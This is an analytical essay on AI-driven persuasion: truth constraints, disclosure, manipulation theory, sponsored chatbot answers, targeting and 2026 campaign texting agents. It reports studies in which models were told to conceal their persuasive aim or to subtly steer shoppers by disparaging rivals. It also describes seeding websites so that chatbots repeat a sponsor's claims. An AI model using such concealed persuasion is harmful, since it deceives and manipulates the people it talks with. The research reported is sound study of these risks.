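Requiring a persuader to use only accurate arguments seems to matter much more when the persuader is arguing for something untrue. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a model argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false. When GPT-4o argued for a theory and was free to lie, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the share of plainly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief fell to 4.6 points. The same instruction barely affected the model's ability to talk people out of a theory.

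This seems to conflict with the British study, in which inaccurate claims did not detectably increase persuasion. The results probably differ because each side of an ordinary policy dispute has plenty of true things to say. A model arguing for higher railway subsidies can replace its false claims with true ones, but a model arguing that the moon landings were staged soon runs out of true claims. A ban on false statements would therefore weaken a disinformation campaign considerably but leave an ordinary political campaign about as persuasive as before.

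The remaining 4.6 points are harder to deal with. The model used mostly true claims to support mostly false theories. Some of the effect may come from the false claims that got through, but the rest looks like paltering. For example, an accurate history of a real government cover-up can make an imaginary one seem more likely.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives developers little reason to expect listeners to filter out false claims themselves. Participants answered questions in science, logic and probability, discussed some of them with an AI, and could then change their answers. One version of the AI always argued for the right answer and another always for the wrong one. When participants learned after each conversation whether their new answer was correct, they came to follow the accurate version 67% of the time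 and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate version persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Voters usually lack such feedback, and someone who accepts a false claim about a tax plan may not find out for years, if ever.

### What a truth test leaves out

Advocates may lawfully argue only one side, and much of public life relies on this. A trade union that campaigns for a higher minimum wage doesn't have to present the employers' case, because voters expect the employers to do that themselves. A developer that required every customer to present the other side fairly would in effect forbid campaigning.

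It makes more sense to demand a balanced account from people whose job is to advise. A patient who asks a doctor about two treatments is entitled to hear the case for both, and would feel cheated to learn that the doctor had decided beforehand to talk her into one of them. So the standard of honesty a speaker has to meet depends partly on the role in which the listener consults them.

Truth tests have a more basic problem with claims about values, such as "Family matters more than career," which have no agreed truth value. Some philosophers hold that such claims are still true or false, but they have no accepted method a reviewer could use to check them. A campaign to change what people care about could consist almost entirely of claims that a fact-checker couldn't assess.

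A message can get a perfect score for accuracy while using evidence selectively and putting pressure on what a voter thinks important. In the American election study, one pro-Harris message reported that 46% of people in a survey thought a woman president would handle education better and that 45% thought so about healthcare. It then praised Harris's honesty and called her a compelling choice. The fact-checking model gave the message 100 out of 100. But the same figures mean that, on each issue, more than half of those surveyed did not say a woman would do better, and whether honesty should outweigh a candidate's policies is a value judgement.

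### American courts and political falsehood

American judges also resist truth tests, out of concern about who would apply them. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under federal law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Four of the six justices said that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, has no general exception for false statements, and that the usual remedy for a false statement is a true one. The other two would have allowed some narrower laws, but warned that a government with broad power to prosecute falsehood could use it selectively against unpopular speakers. Courts still permit punishment for fraud, perjury and defamation, where a lie does a specific kind of harm.

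In 2024, California tried a narrower law for elections, AB 2839. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, it banned anyone from knowingly and with malice distributing election communications with certain "materially deceptive" content in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a satirical election video, sued on the day the governor signed the law.

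In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), federal judge John A. Mendez held California's AB 2839 unconstitutional and permanently barred the state from enforcing it against Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) reports that he found the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. He also objected to its vagueness. *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls, says he found that the law's idea of electoral harm lacked "objective, workable standards".

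Mendez had already struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have made social media platforms remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates. He ruled that a federal statute, Section 230, overrode it, so his decision did not depend on whether a state may police political truth. California appealed on 19 September 2025. The two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026, and the arguments HLLI describes from the second brief concern AB 2655. The appeal appears to be pending.

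The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a developer may forbid its customers to lie. It would still face some of the problems that worried the judges. Its staff would have to rule on disputed claims during a campaign, and the American accuracy gap suggests that even an impartial process would restrict one party more than the other. The rule is much easier to defend for claims with settled answers, such as the date of an election or the documents a voter has to bring.

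### The false citizens and the leaning assistant

Fact-checkers who examined each post from the ministry's fake citizen accounts would find no false statements, but a rule against paltering (misleading people with true statements) would catch more of the deception. Suppose ten thousand of the accounts post accurate figures on falling crime. Readers will falsely infer that many people have independently noticed the fall and are pleased about it, though none of the posts contains that claim.

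A reviewer can't detect this paltering from the posts alone, because the same figures in the same words would have misled nobody about public opinion if ten thousand real citizens had posted them. The reviewer has to know that one ministry runs all the accounts, and fact-checking the posts won't reveal that.

The leaning assistant is a better test of the strictest standard. A woman might ask it whether to move her father into a care home, and it might discuss her duty to him first and at length, then mention her own health and marriage only in the last line. She forms no false belief about care homes, so it is hard to say that the answer palters (misleads her with true statements). But she could still complain that she asked for advice and got advocacy. An assistant that people consult as an adviser owes them a fair account of the other side, which a campaign does not.

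The assistant's influence probably depends in part on this trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them while remaining truthful. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data leaned towards the other party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a more general warning, that language models "may present information in a biased or selective way". Users of the leaning assistant get no warning of either kind.

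The lean is hard to measure because there is no agreed neutral standpoint on moral questions. A developer can avoid part of the problem by asking the model the same few thousand questions with and without the operator's order. The difference between the two sets of answers shows what the order changed, whether or not the original answers were neutral. But it doesn't show that the order was illicit. A church could give the same order to its own assistant and openly offer that assistant as a source of Catholic advice, and its users would have little to complain about.

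## Disclosing who is speaking and why

The church's Catholic assistant differs from the leaning one because the church tells its users about the lean. This openness is easier to check than truth or good reasoning, because a reviewer doesn't have to rule on disputed facts or decide which fears are proportionate. The reviewer can often just compare the operator's instructions with what the audience could know.

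A campaign can disclose who sponsors it, that an AI is speaking, or that it aims to persuade, and it can disclose any of these without the others. Suppose a chatbot on a drug company's website introduces itself as the company's AI helper. Patients know who the sponsor is and that they are talking to a machine. But they may assume the chatbot is there for customer service and not realize that the company has instructed it to talk them out of buying a cheaper generic.

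Lawmakers have paid most attention to telling people when they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, but it does not govern chatbots. Most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters that an AI is texting them, according to CBS News.

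### Manipulation as hidden influence

The main philosophical argument for disclosure comes from *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. On this view, people who know that someone is trying to sway them can take that into account and discount or resist the influence. They can't do this when the influence is hidden, so a decision that feels like their own is partly someone else's.

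They illustrate this with two groups of friends. Both know someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. One group wants company and puts the finest martinis in front of him. He can see what they are doing, so if he gives in, they have tempted him but not manipulated him. The other group knows that he worries about his weight, and quietly posts articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He reads them and stays sober. On this account, his friends have manipulated him, even though he would agree that he made the better decision.

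Open manipulation is an obvious problem for the account. When a grown son tells his mother that a parent who loved him would lend him the money, she knows exactly what he wants and how he is trying to get it. Susser and colleagues reply that he has coerced her if she can't resist the guilt, and that if she can resist but gives in anyway, she has acted for a bad reason.

This reply is unconvincing. The son has not taken away any of his mother's options, so "coercion" is the wrong word even if she finds the guilt overwhelming. And if he moved her with a bad reason, he chose it for its effect on her, and she would complain about that. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Radim Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. That describes Iago well, but it doesn't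 describe the son, who openly says he wants money.

The account also has to deal with harmless influence that goes unnoticed. A man calming a frightened friend slows his own speech, and this works partly because the friend isn't aware of it. Cass Sunstein raises a similar difficulty about graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which is whether the government must also explain the psychological mechanism that makes the pictures work if hidden influence is manipulation.

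Susser and colleagues answer that people get by on reliable assumptions. A smoker who sees the picture can guess that health officials want to put her off smoking, and roughly how. The influence would be hidden in the relevant sense only if it violated those assumptions, for instance if the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers. The influence of the man with the slow voice isn't hidden either, since people expect their friends to soothe them.

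This is a good fix, and it gives a reviewer a practical question to ask about AI: what do ordinary users assume when they open a particular product? People expect a candidate's texting agent to try to win their vote, but they don't expect that of an assistant that helps with their children's homework.

The repair doesn't cover every case, however. Friends who share articles usually hope to influence their readers, and most people know this. It isn't clear that the friends who posted about calories defeated any assumption or did anything wrong. Defining manipulation as hidden influence therefore seems to exclude some manipulation, such as guilt trips, and to include some conduct that few people would condemn.

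Concealment may be a useful guide for a detector, because operators who want an AI to conceal something usually have to tell it to in writing. Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A reviewer who looks for manipulative practices doesn't have to prove that anyone's mind changed.

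### What a sponsor could admit

Another test is whether the sponsor could defend the influence openly. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of requirement the publicity principle, and Richard Thaler and Sunstein adopted it for nudges, arguing that a government should not choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* quotes them objecting to some hidden influence because it is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor".

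The principle handles harmless influence better than the hidden-influence account does. The man with the slow voice would happily admit what he was doing, and the friends who posted the articles probably would too.

The publicity principle also fails to rule out open manipulation. A transport ministry that ran films of grieving families to make drivers ashamed of speeding would willingly defend them at a press conference. This may be a weak objection, since many people would agree with the ministry, but a popular government might be just as willing to defend shaming a religious minority out of its customs. What a sponsor can say in public depends on what the public will tolerate, and majorities tolerate a good deal when they are not the target. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* likewise argues that satisfying the principle does not necessarily make a nudge acceptable.

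The principle also concerns what a sponsor could disclose, whether or not it does. Even a sponsor that discloses something may reveal very little. Luc Bovens's *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008) distinguishes between disclosing a type of influence and making each instance of it visible. For example, a school discloses the type when it announces that it arranges its cafeteria to encourage healthy eating, and a pupil spots an instance when she later notices that the carrots are at the front.

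If a government announced that it was putting subliminal anti-drug messages into television programmes, everyone would know about the policy but no viewer would notice any of the messages. Bovens therefore requires that a watchful person should in principle be able to unmask every nudge. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* specifies that this person must be able to work out from the nudge itself who is behind it, what they want, and how they are trying to get it.

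For AI, a line in the terms of service saying that "answers may reflect our partners' interests" discloses only the type of influence, while a notice beside an answer that a partner paid to influence discloses the instance. Disclosing the instance can be hard, as with the leaning assistant. Its operator could publish its moral outlook on the front page, but the woman asking about a care home for her father still couldn't find the lean by reading the answer she received. Disclosing the type may be the most anyone can ask of such a product, and it would at least let her choose a different one.

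### Whether disclosure weakens influence

According to Bovens, the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". If he is right, disclosure protects people from influence they would not want but also weakens some influence that would do them good.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015) with advance directives, the forms on which people record what treatment they want if they become too ill to say. Graduates of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* filled in a hypothetical form. (The paper gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form with the answers favouring either comfort or prolonging life already ticked, and participants could change them.

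Among people who had no warning, 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when it wasn't, a gap of about 17 percentage points averaged over five treatments. When the researchers explained the defaults beforehand, the gap shrank to about 10 points. The warning also said that other participants had received the opposite default, so participants had little reason to take their own default as expert advice.

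This casts some doubt on the idea that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other fact. The participants were educated people making a serious, if imaginary, decision, and a tick they knew was arbitrary still seems to have swayed some of them. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that people may be able to resist a nudge that isn't transparent. The experiment suggests that people may also fail to resist a transparent one.

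Telling people that an AI is speaking seems to do even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write messages supporting four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They showed 1,601 Americans one message each, attributed to an expert AI, to a human policy expert, or to no one.

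The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet the label made a difference of only about 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points. Older people may have responded less well to messages with the AI label than to those with the human label.

Other studies have found that an AI label does matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. But people can be moved by an argument they judge to be weak, and Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in support. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a more direct exception, a study of 554 people in which discussing COVID-19 conspiracy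 theories with a language model reduced belief in them more when participants thought they were talking to a human. The vaccine chatbot may therefore lose some of its effect if it discloses that it is an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide the clearest evidence on intent. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. They gave the bot the information-heavy instructions that had worked best in the earlier British study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those instructions included an order not to tell users that the goal was to persuade them.

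Every participant learned that the outreach came from "a campaign promoting this policy". One group got no other notice. Another saw a card and a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same card with an added warning that the operator had instructed the bot to change their opinion. This group also saw the instructions, which included an order to conceal the goal.

Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group with no notice, by 13.1 points in the group with the AI notice, and by 6.3 points in the group with the warning about intent. The AI notice probably made little difference because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of people in every group, including those without a label, said they had been.

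The bot lost half its influence when people were warned of its aim, but this doesn't show that half its influence was manipulation. The warning also revealed that the campaign had told the bot to hide that aim, which is a good reason to distrust a campaign even if its arguments are sound. A campaign that openly said it wanted to persuade might lose much less influence. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the aim from the effect of learning that it was hidden, because participants were told both or neither. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them and still changed their views.

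Real campaigns also differ from the experiment in ways that could affect the results. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas a voter who sees such a warning can leave. The researchers also picked 60 issues on which AI had already proved persuasive. People may stop noticing the warning after they have seen it many times.

A label that doesn't reduce a message's influence can do little to protect the audience, but it may still be worth having because disclosure also helps people outside the conversation. When a campaign has to put its name on its messages, journalists can compare what it tells different groups, opponents can answer it, and voters can punish it. This requires naming the sponsor. An "AI-generated" notice doesn't do that, so on this evidence the disclosure lawmakers have favoured for chatbots provides little protection or accountability. Disclosing intent seems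 to protect people more, but it relies on sponsors to describe their own instructions honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Paid placement in chatbot answers

A sponsor is especially easy to overlook when it pays to appear in or beside a chatbot's answers. According to LeoDex's *OpenAI bans political ads as ChatGPT begins ad testing in US*, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for American users of its free and "Go" tiers. OpenAI prohibits advertisements for or against political figures, ballot measures and socially contested issues.

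Users can recognise and ignore a separate advertisement, although many find this hard even on a search page. It is much harder when the promotion is part of the advice. The Princeton experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared five ways of promoting sponsored books. In the table, "detection" is the share of the products a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

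| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels read "Sponsored", and the warning said that the chatbot would promote some of the books. Together they lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to be subtle lowered that share much more, because the chatbot toned down its sales pitch, but it also made the promotion harder to notice.

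The chatbot's methods suggest why the labels did so little. It described sponsored books at length and with enthusiasm, but the techniques most strongly associated with its success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The researchers did not vary these techniques independently, so the techniques may not have caused that success. Shoppers who see a "Sponsored" label learn that someone paid to promote a thriller, but not that the chatbot deliberately described the biography next to it without enthusiasm.

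Participants also seem to have learned something new when the researchers explained the experiment afterwards. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points after the explanation in all three groups whose chatbot was instructed to persuade. The fall was just as large among those who had seen the labels all along.

The sponsored shopping assistant fails if its recommendations are unlabelled, because customers can't tell that a manufacturer has paid for them. Labelling them meets the usual standard for online shops and lets regulators and competitors see which products the retailer promotes, but it makes customers scarcely safer. The retailer could also disclose that it has instructed the assistant to steer customers towards certain products and away from others. The British experiment gives some reason to hope that this would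 work better, though nobody appears to have tried it on shoppers.

### Shaping what chatbots read

OpenAI bans political advertisements, but campaigns can still change the material that chatbots draw on. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes how candidates did this in 2026. Run for Something, an organisation that encourages liberal-leaning people to stand for office, built a system that shows candidates what chatbots tell voters about them. Its chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. A consultant quoted in the report advises them to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

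One of the organisation's candidates was running for the board of a Denver-area transit district, and chatbots seemed unable to answer questions about the race. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race.

The voters got accurate information about a real election, and the candidate's opponents benefited too, so it is hard to object to this case. But the method also hides the sponsor. Someone who reads a candidate's website knows who wrote it and discounts the praise. If a chatbot repeats the praise in its own neutral tone, the voter may take it for an independent assessment. She can ask for sources, but then has to open the links and work out who is behind each page.

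A less scrupulous sponsor could publish fifty websites with bland names and wait for chatbots to repeat their claims. No one in the conversation would be lying about who they were, and the chatbot's developer would have given no improper instruction. A detector that reviewed the conversation would find an ordinary question and a responsible-looking answer. If the sponsor had used an AI to write the websites, the evidence would be in those requests. Developers can reduce the problem by having chatbots name the source of a claim in the answer and say when the source has an interest in it. This would make the individual instance of persuasion visible, as Bovens recommends, but only when the chatbot can tell who owns the page.

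### The ministry's false citizens

The ministry's false citizens are the clearest case of failed disclosure, though their posts, read one by one, largely met the earlier criteria. The accounts conceal the sponsor, the use of AI and the purpose. They also mislead people reading a discussion, who rely heavily on the assumption that different names belong to different people.

The ministry fails the publicity principle too, because it can't admit to the practice and still continue it. If it added "this account belongs to the ministry" to every profile, the apparent crowd would disappear, leaving only facts the ministry could have posted under its own name. American law has a separate rule against covert propaganda by federal agencies.

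Disclosure rules should still let some people speak anonymously. A dissident who posts under a false name hides her identity from a government that might imprison her, and a rule that exposed her would do more harm than most propaganda. The ministry, by contrast, pretends to be many people who are independent of the state. A rule against pretending to be a crowd would prohibit what the ministry does without exposing the dissident.

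Such a rule is also easier to enforce than a general duty of disclosure, because the developer can see a request for posts in the voices of four hundred invented citizens. The request alone isn't proof, since a polling firm might ask for the same voices to test a questionnaire, and a novelist might want a few dozen. The reviewer has to find out whether anyone publishes the posts as the words of real people, and the model's logs may not show where the text went.

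## Targeting

A sponsor can give its name, admit that it wants to persuade, and still use data about its listeners to tell each of them something different. Critics call this targeting, but the word covers practices as different as printing a leaflet in Polish and texting a gambler on payday, and people who object to it often have different complaints.

### Four practices

The mildest form of targeting is choosing an audience by place or language. A candidate who wants to save a rural hospital might advertise in the towns that use it and print some leaflets in Polish because many residents speak it. She needs no data about any individual. Voters would have grounds to complain only if she contradicted herself, for instance by promising to keep the maternity ward in the Polish leaflets and to save money by closing it in the English ones.

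Adapting to what a person has just said is ordinary too. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom, used one scenario in which a human campaigner adapts arguments to the views a person expresses and another, worded almost identically, in which a chatbot does so. A voter who complains about bus fares can hardly object to a reply about bus fares, but she might object if the campaign stored her remark and used it months later for something she never expected.

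Adapting to an inferred trait means acting on something the person hasn't said. Suppose a campaign guesses from a man's shopping that he is religious, and sends him arguments from scripture. The guess may be right and the arguments sound, but he can still object that his shopping was none of the campaign's business. He also can't correct a guess he doesn't know about. World Journal's *競選新助手 AI大數據改寫候選人拜票術 減少繁瑣工作* describes VotersAI, a Californian start-up whose system analyses voters' age, occupation, language background and likely party. The company's examples are mild, such as turning a policy into a short social media post for young voters. One of its founders says campaigns aren't free to use even public data however they like.

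The last practice is timing or wording a message to exploit a known weakness. A betting company knows that a customer has tried to stop gambling and that his wages arrive on Fridays, so it texts him a free bet on Friday evening. Sending it is still wrong even though the text is truthful and names its sender, because the company has picked the time when he is least able to act on his own judgement.

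Of the four, only exploiting a weakness is objectionable in itself. It is hard to detect from the data alone, because the same fact can indicate an interest or a weakness. An unemployed woman has good reason to want to hear a candidate's plans for jobs, but she may also be desperate enough to believe a false promise of one. A rule against using employment data would stop both the message about the plans and the one making the false promise, while a reviewer who read them could tell them apart.

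Any of these practices can also be used to make incompatible promises. A politician who promised commuters a motorway at one meeting and promised villagers at another to cancel it used to risk a reporter hearing both promises. When the promises are sent in private messages, only the campaign sees both. By contrast, telling nurses about hospitals and farmers about subsidies is harmless if the candidate can keep both promises and would repeat either to the other group.

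### The texting agents of the 2026 midterms

The campaign agents that texted American voters in 2026 combined several of these practices, beginning with a list of voters. KPBS's *The new robocall* (2024) explains that campaigns in California can buy voter registration lists from the county, and that these usually include a person's name, address, party and voting history, and increasingly a mobile number. A Republican strategist quoted in Javaid's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) says that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone replies.

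Tom Carroll, a founder of the vendor Convos, told CBS News that clients supply the agent with their website, speeches, press releases and "anything that they want the agent to know", and that it discusses nothing else. This makes it harder for an agent to promise the motorway to one voter and its cancellation to another, unless the campaign has loaded both promises. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, has a second bot check each answer before it goes out. The firm says it has trained its agents in deep canvassing, a technique in which the canvasser listens at length and with sympathy before trying to persuade.

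Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that Convos encourages its clients to disclose in the first text that voters are messaging an AI. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, claims that some people talk for longer when they know it's an AI. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and he has a financial interest in the product. Javaid reports that North Dakota and California require the disclosure.

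Most recipients ignore the texts. In April, an outside group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to message voters it believed were undecided, in support of a liberal candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The table compares the group's figures, from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), with those CBS News gives for Vector and for Ace Parsi's congressional campaign in West Virginia. The last row gives the Democratic door-knocking total from Greenwood (2026), in *Q&A*, for comparison.

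| Outreach | Attempts | Replies or conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi campaign, texts | 23,000 | about 400 | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts, texts | over 1.1 million | over 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political, texts | over 3 million | over 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Democratic and progressive canvassers, doors | 217.3 million | 42.8 million | 20% |

These shares are lower than the 5% to 10% response rate that Vector's Marty Santalucia gave Javaid. Both may be right, because he also said that only 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts, and Vector may count only those longer exchanges as conversations. Either way, door-to-door volunteers had over a thousand times as many conversations as Vector's agents.

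The agents give campaigns more information than most doorstep conversations do. Campaign staff use Convos's 0-to-100 support score to decide whom to pursue and whom to leave alone. Parsi's campaign manager said she also received every chat in full, with a summary. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* adds that Convos tells clients which questions and frustrations come up most often. Low scores don't always end contact, since Parsi himself phoned voters whom the system rated as strongly opposed to him.

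Santalucia told CBS News about an exchange he had watched live. The agent told a woman at the start that it was a "digital assistant". After 30 to 45 minutes, she was telling it how she had come to terms with her parents' racism. When it asked why she had shared so much, she replied that she had never told anyone before, but that it had asked the right questions. A vendor chose this story to show how well its product listens, so it doesn't show what a typical conversation is like. Still, she knew she was talking to a machine, and CBS News asks whether voters understand who else will read what they write. Santalucia also said that an agent can be set to persuade voters by relating their own experiences to the campaign's cause.

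Nobody appears to have measured whether these agents changed any votes. Parsi lost in November to Riley Moore, who took 59.4%, according to Premium Times' *U.S. Lawmaker Who Made Christian Genocide Claim Against Nigeria Re-Elected to Congress*. The Wisconsin candidate won easily. Neither result is much evidence of the agents' effect, because Parsi's agent talked to about 400 people in a heavily Republican state and the Wisconsin race was lopsided. In NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists thought AI-made advertisements, a different use of the technology, had done little. One of them, the Republican Brendan Steinhauser, expects consultants to use this election's data to aim such advertisements at individuals in the next, "based on their behavior online".

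### Does personalisation persuade?

Steinhauser also expects such advertisements to become more effective over time. The experiments give him only partial support.

The best-known evidence on his side is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), by Sandra Matz and colleagues. They had ChatGPT write messages tailored to psychological profiles, such as a phone advertisement for extraverts or an appeal for climate action based on particular moral values. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the personalised messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones, even though ChatGPT was given only a short prompt naming the trait.

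In the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts published *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, which found contrary evidence. They built a web application that gave GPT-4 each participant's demographic and political details and had it write that person a message about a policy. Among 8,587 people, tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Giving the model more details, or different ones, did not make its messages more persuasive.

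Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants debate a set topic online with either another person or GPT-4 (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with those details had 81.2% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without them. When GPT-4 lacked the details, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant.

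*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) overstates the evidence when it cites the 81.2% as part of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. The figure compares a machine that has personal data with a human who has none, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of replacing the human. Its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 26% to 161%. There is no consensus either, because the large British study in *Science* described under truthfulness found that personalisation added less than one percentage point.

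Newer findings are still mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals, some personalised, some generic, and some personalised for the wrong kind of person. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The wrongly personalised appeals did worst in both.

That last result may explain part of the conflict. If a message meant for someone else is worse than a generic one, an experiment that compares matched messages with mismatched ones will overstate the power of personalisation. Several of the tests by Matz and colleagues made roughly this comparison, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with good generic ones.

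The studies also measure success differently. Matz and colleagues often asked people how persuasive they found a message, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to people's physiological signals without telling them, treats perceived persuasiveness and actual attitude change as separate outcomes. The distinction matters because, in experiments the paper describes, changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

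"Personalisation" also means different things, as Akbulut and colleagues point out when they discuss these conflicting results. Knowing that a woman is 43 and has a degree does little to predict which argument will move her, though knowing what she values might help more. In a conversation she may tell the model what worries her, which would make most data gathered beforehand redundant. If so, adapting to what people say during the conversation could matter more than adapting to stored data about them, although none of these experiments isolates that comparison.

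On balance, personal data seems to add little to a message that is already well written. A ban on using it would therefore leave most of AI's persuasive power intact, and a detector that looked only for its use would miss most of the persuasion that works. Campaigns can still benefit from targeting, because choosing whom to contact saves money even if no message becomes more convincing.

The evidence is also weakest for the most objectionable kind of targeting, which exploits people's serious weaknesses. The experiments mostly targeted people by demographics, personality or politics. They did not test tactics such as texting recovering gamblers on payday. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers cannot defensibly inflict real harm on participants, so the effect of exploiting a serious weakness will probably remain less well measured than the effect of tailoring a message to someone's age.

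### The European Union's rules

Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, is the European Union's main law on political advertising. It deals with two of the complaints about targeting: the use of private data and the difficulty of comparing what different people are told.

Every political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and the election or law it concerns, and states whether the sponsor targeted it. The label leads to a fuller notice covering how much the sponsor spent and where the money came from. For a targeted advertisement, the sponsor must also disclose which groups it aimed at, what kinds of personal data it used, and whether an AI system did the targeting. The regulation also provides for a public repository of online political advertisements, so that a journalist can compare the motorway promise with its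 cancellation.

A sponsor may use people's personal data to target them online only if the data came from them and they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the sponsor may not profile people by using especially sensitive data, such as their ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation or political opinions. It may not target anyone more than a year below voting age. Parties can still write to their own members and newsletter subscribers.

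These limits mostly cover inferred traits. They barely affect a campaign that chooses websites by their readership, without using data about individuals. A campaign can also lawfully make incompatible promises if its ads are correctly labelled. As the section on disclosure noted, the regulation does not cover chatbots, and a repository of advertisements would not include any of a forty-minute conversation with one.

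Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU before the new rules applied, and Meta followed in July 2025, although the law did not require either company to do so. Both complained of legal uncertainty. Google said the definition of political advertising was too broad for it to reliably identify every ad covered, and Meta called the requirements unworkable.

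The two companies could have carried untargeted advertisements with labels but chose not to. Their withdrawal hurts newcomers most, because established parties already have followers who see their posts for free. Meta also stopped accepting advertisements about "social issues", which it defines to include health, so a charity that wants to promote vaccination may have lost a channel because of a law about elections. An AI developer with a vague duty to police targeting might likewise refuse all political customers. Some developers already forbid voter targeting.

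### The vaccine chatbot and the campaign texting agent

Defenders of targeting can say that it often helps the audience. Suppose few children in a city's Somali-speaking districts have had the measles vaccine. The health agency advertises its chatbot there, in Somali, and has it begin with the worries that local parents have raised. Sending everyone the same English message would bore parents whose children were already vaccinated and fail the parents who needed the information.

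This is a good defence of choosing an audience, a language and a topic, and of some uses of private data. The agency uses medical records when it texts parents whose child has missed a second dose, but most parents would expect a health agency to do that. They would not expect it to buy a list of women who had recently searched for information on miscarriage, even if those women were easier to persuade.

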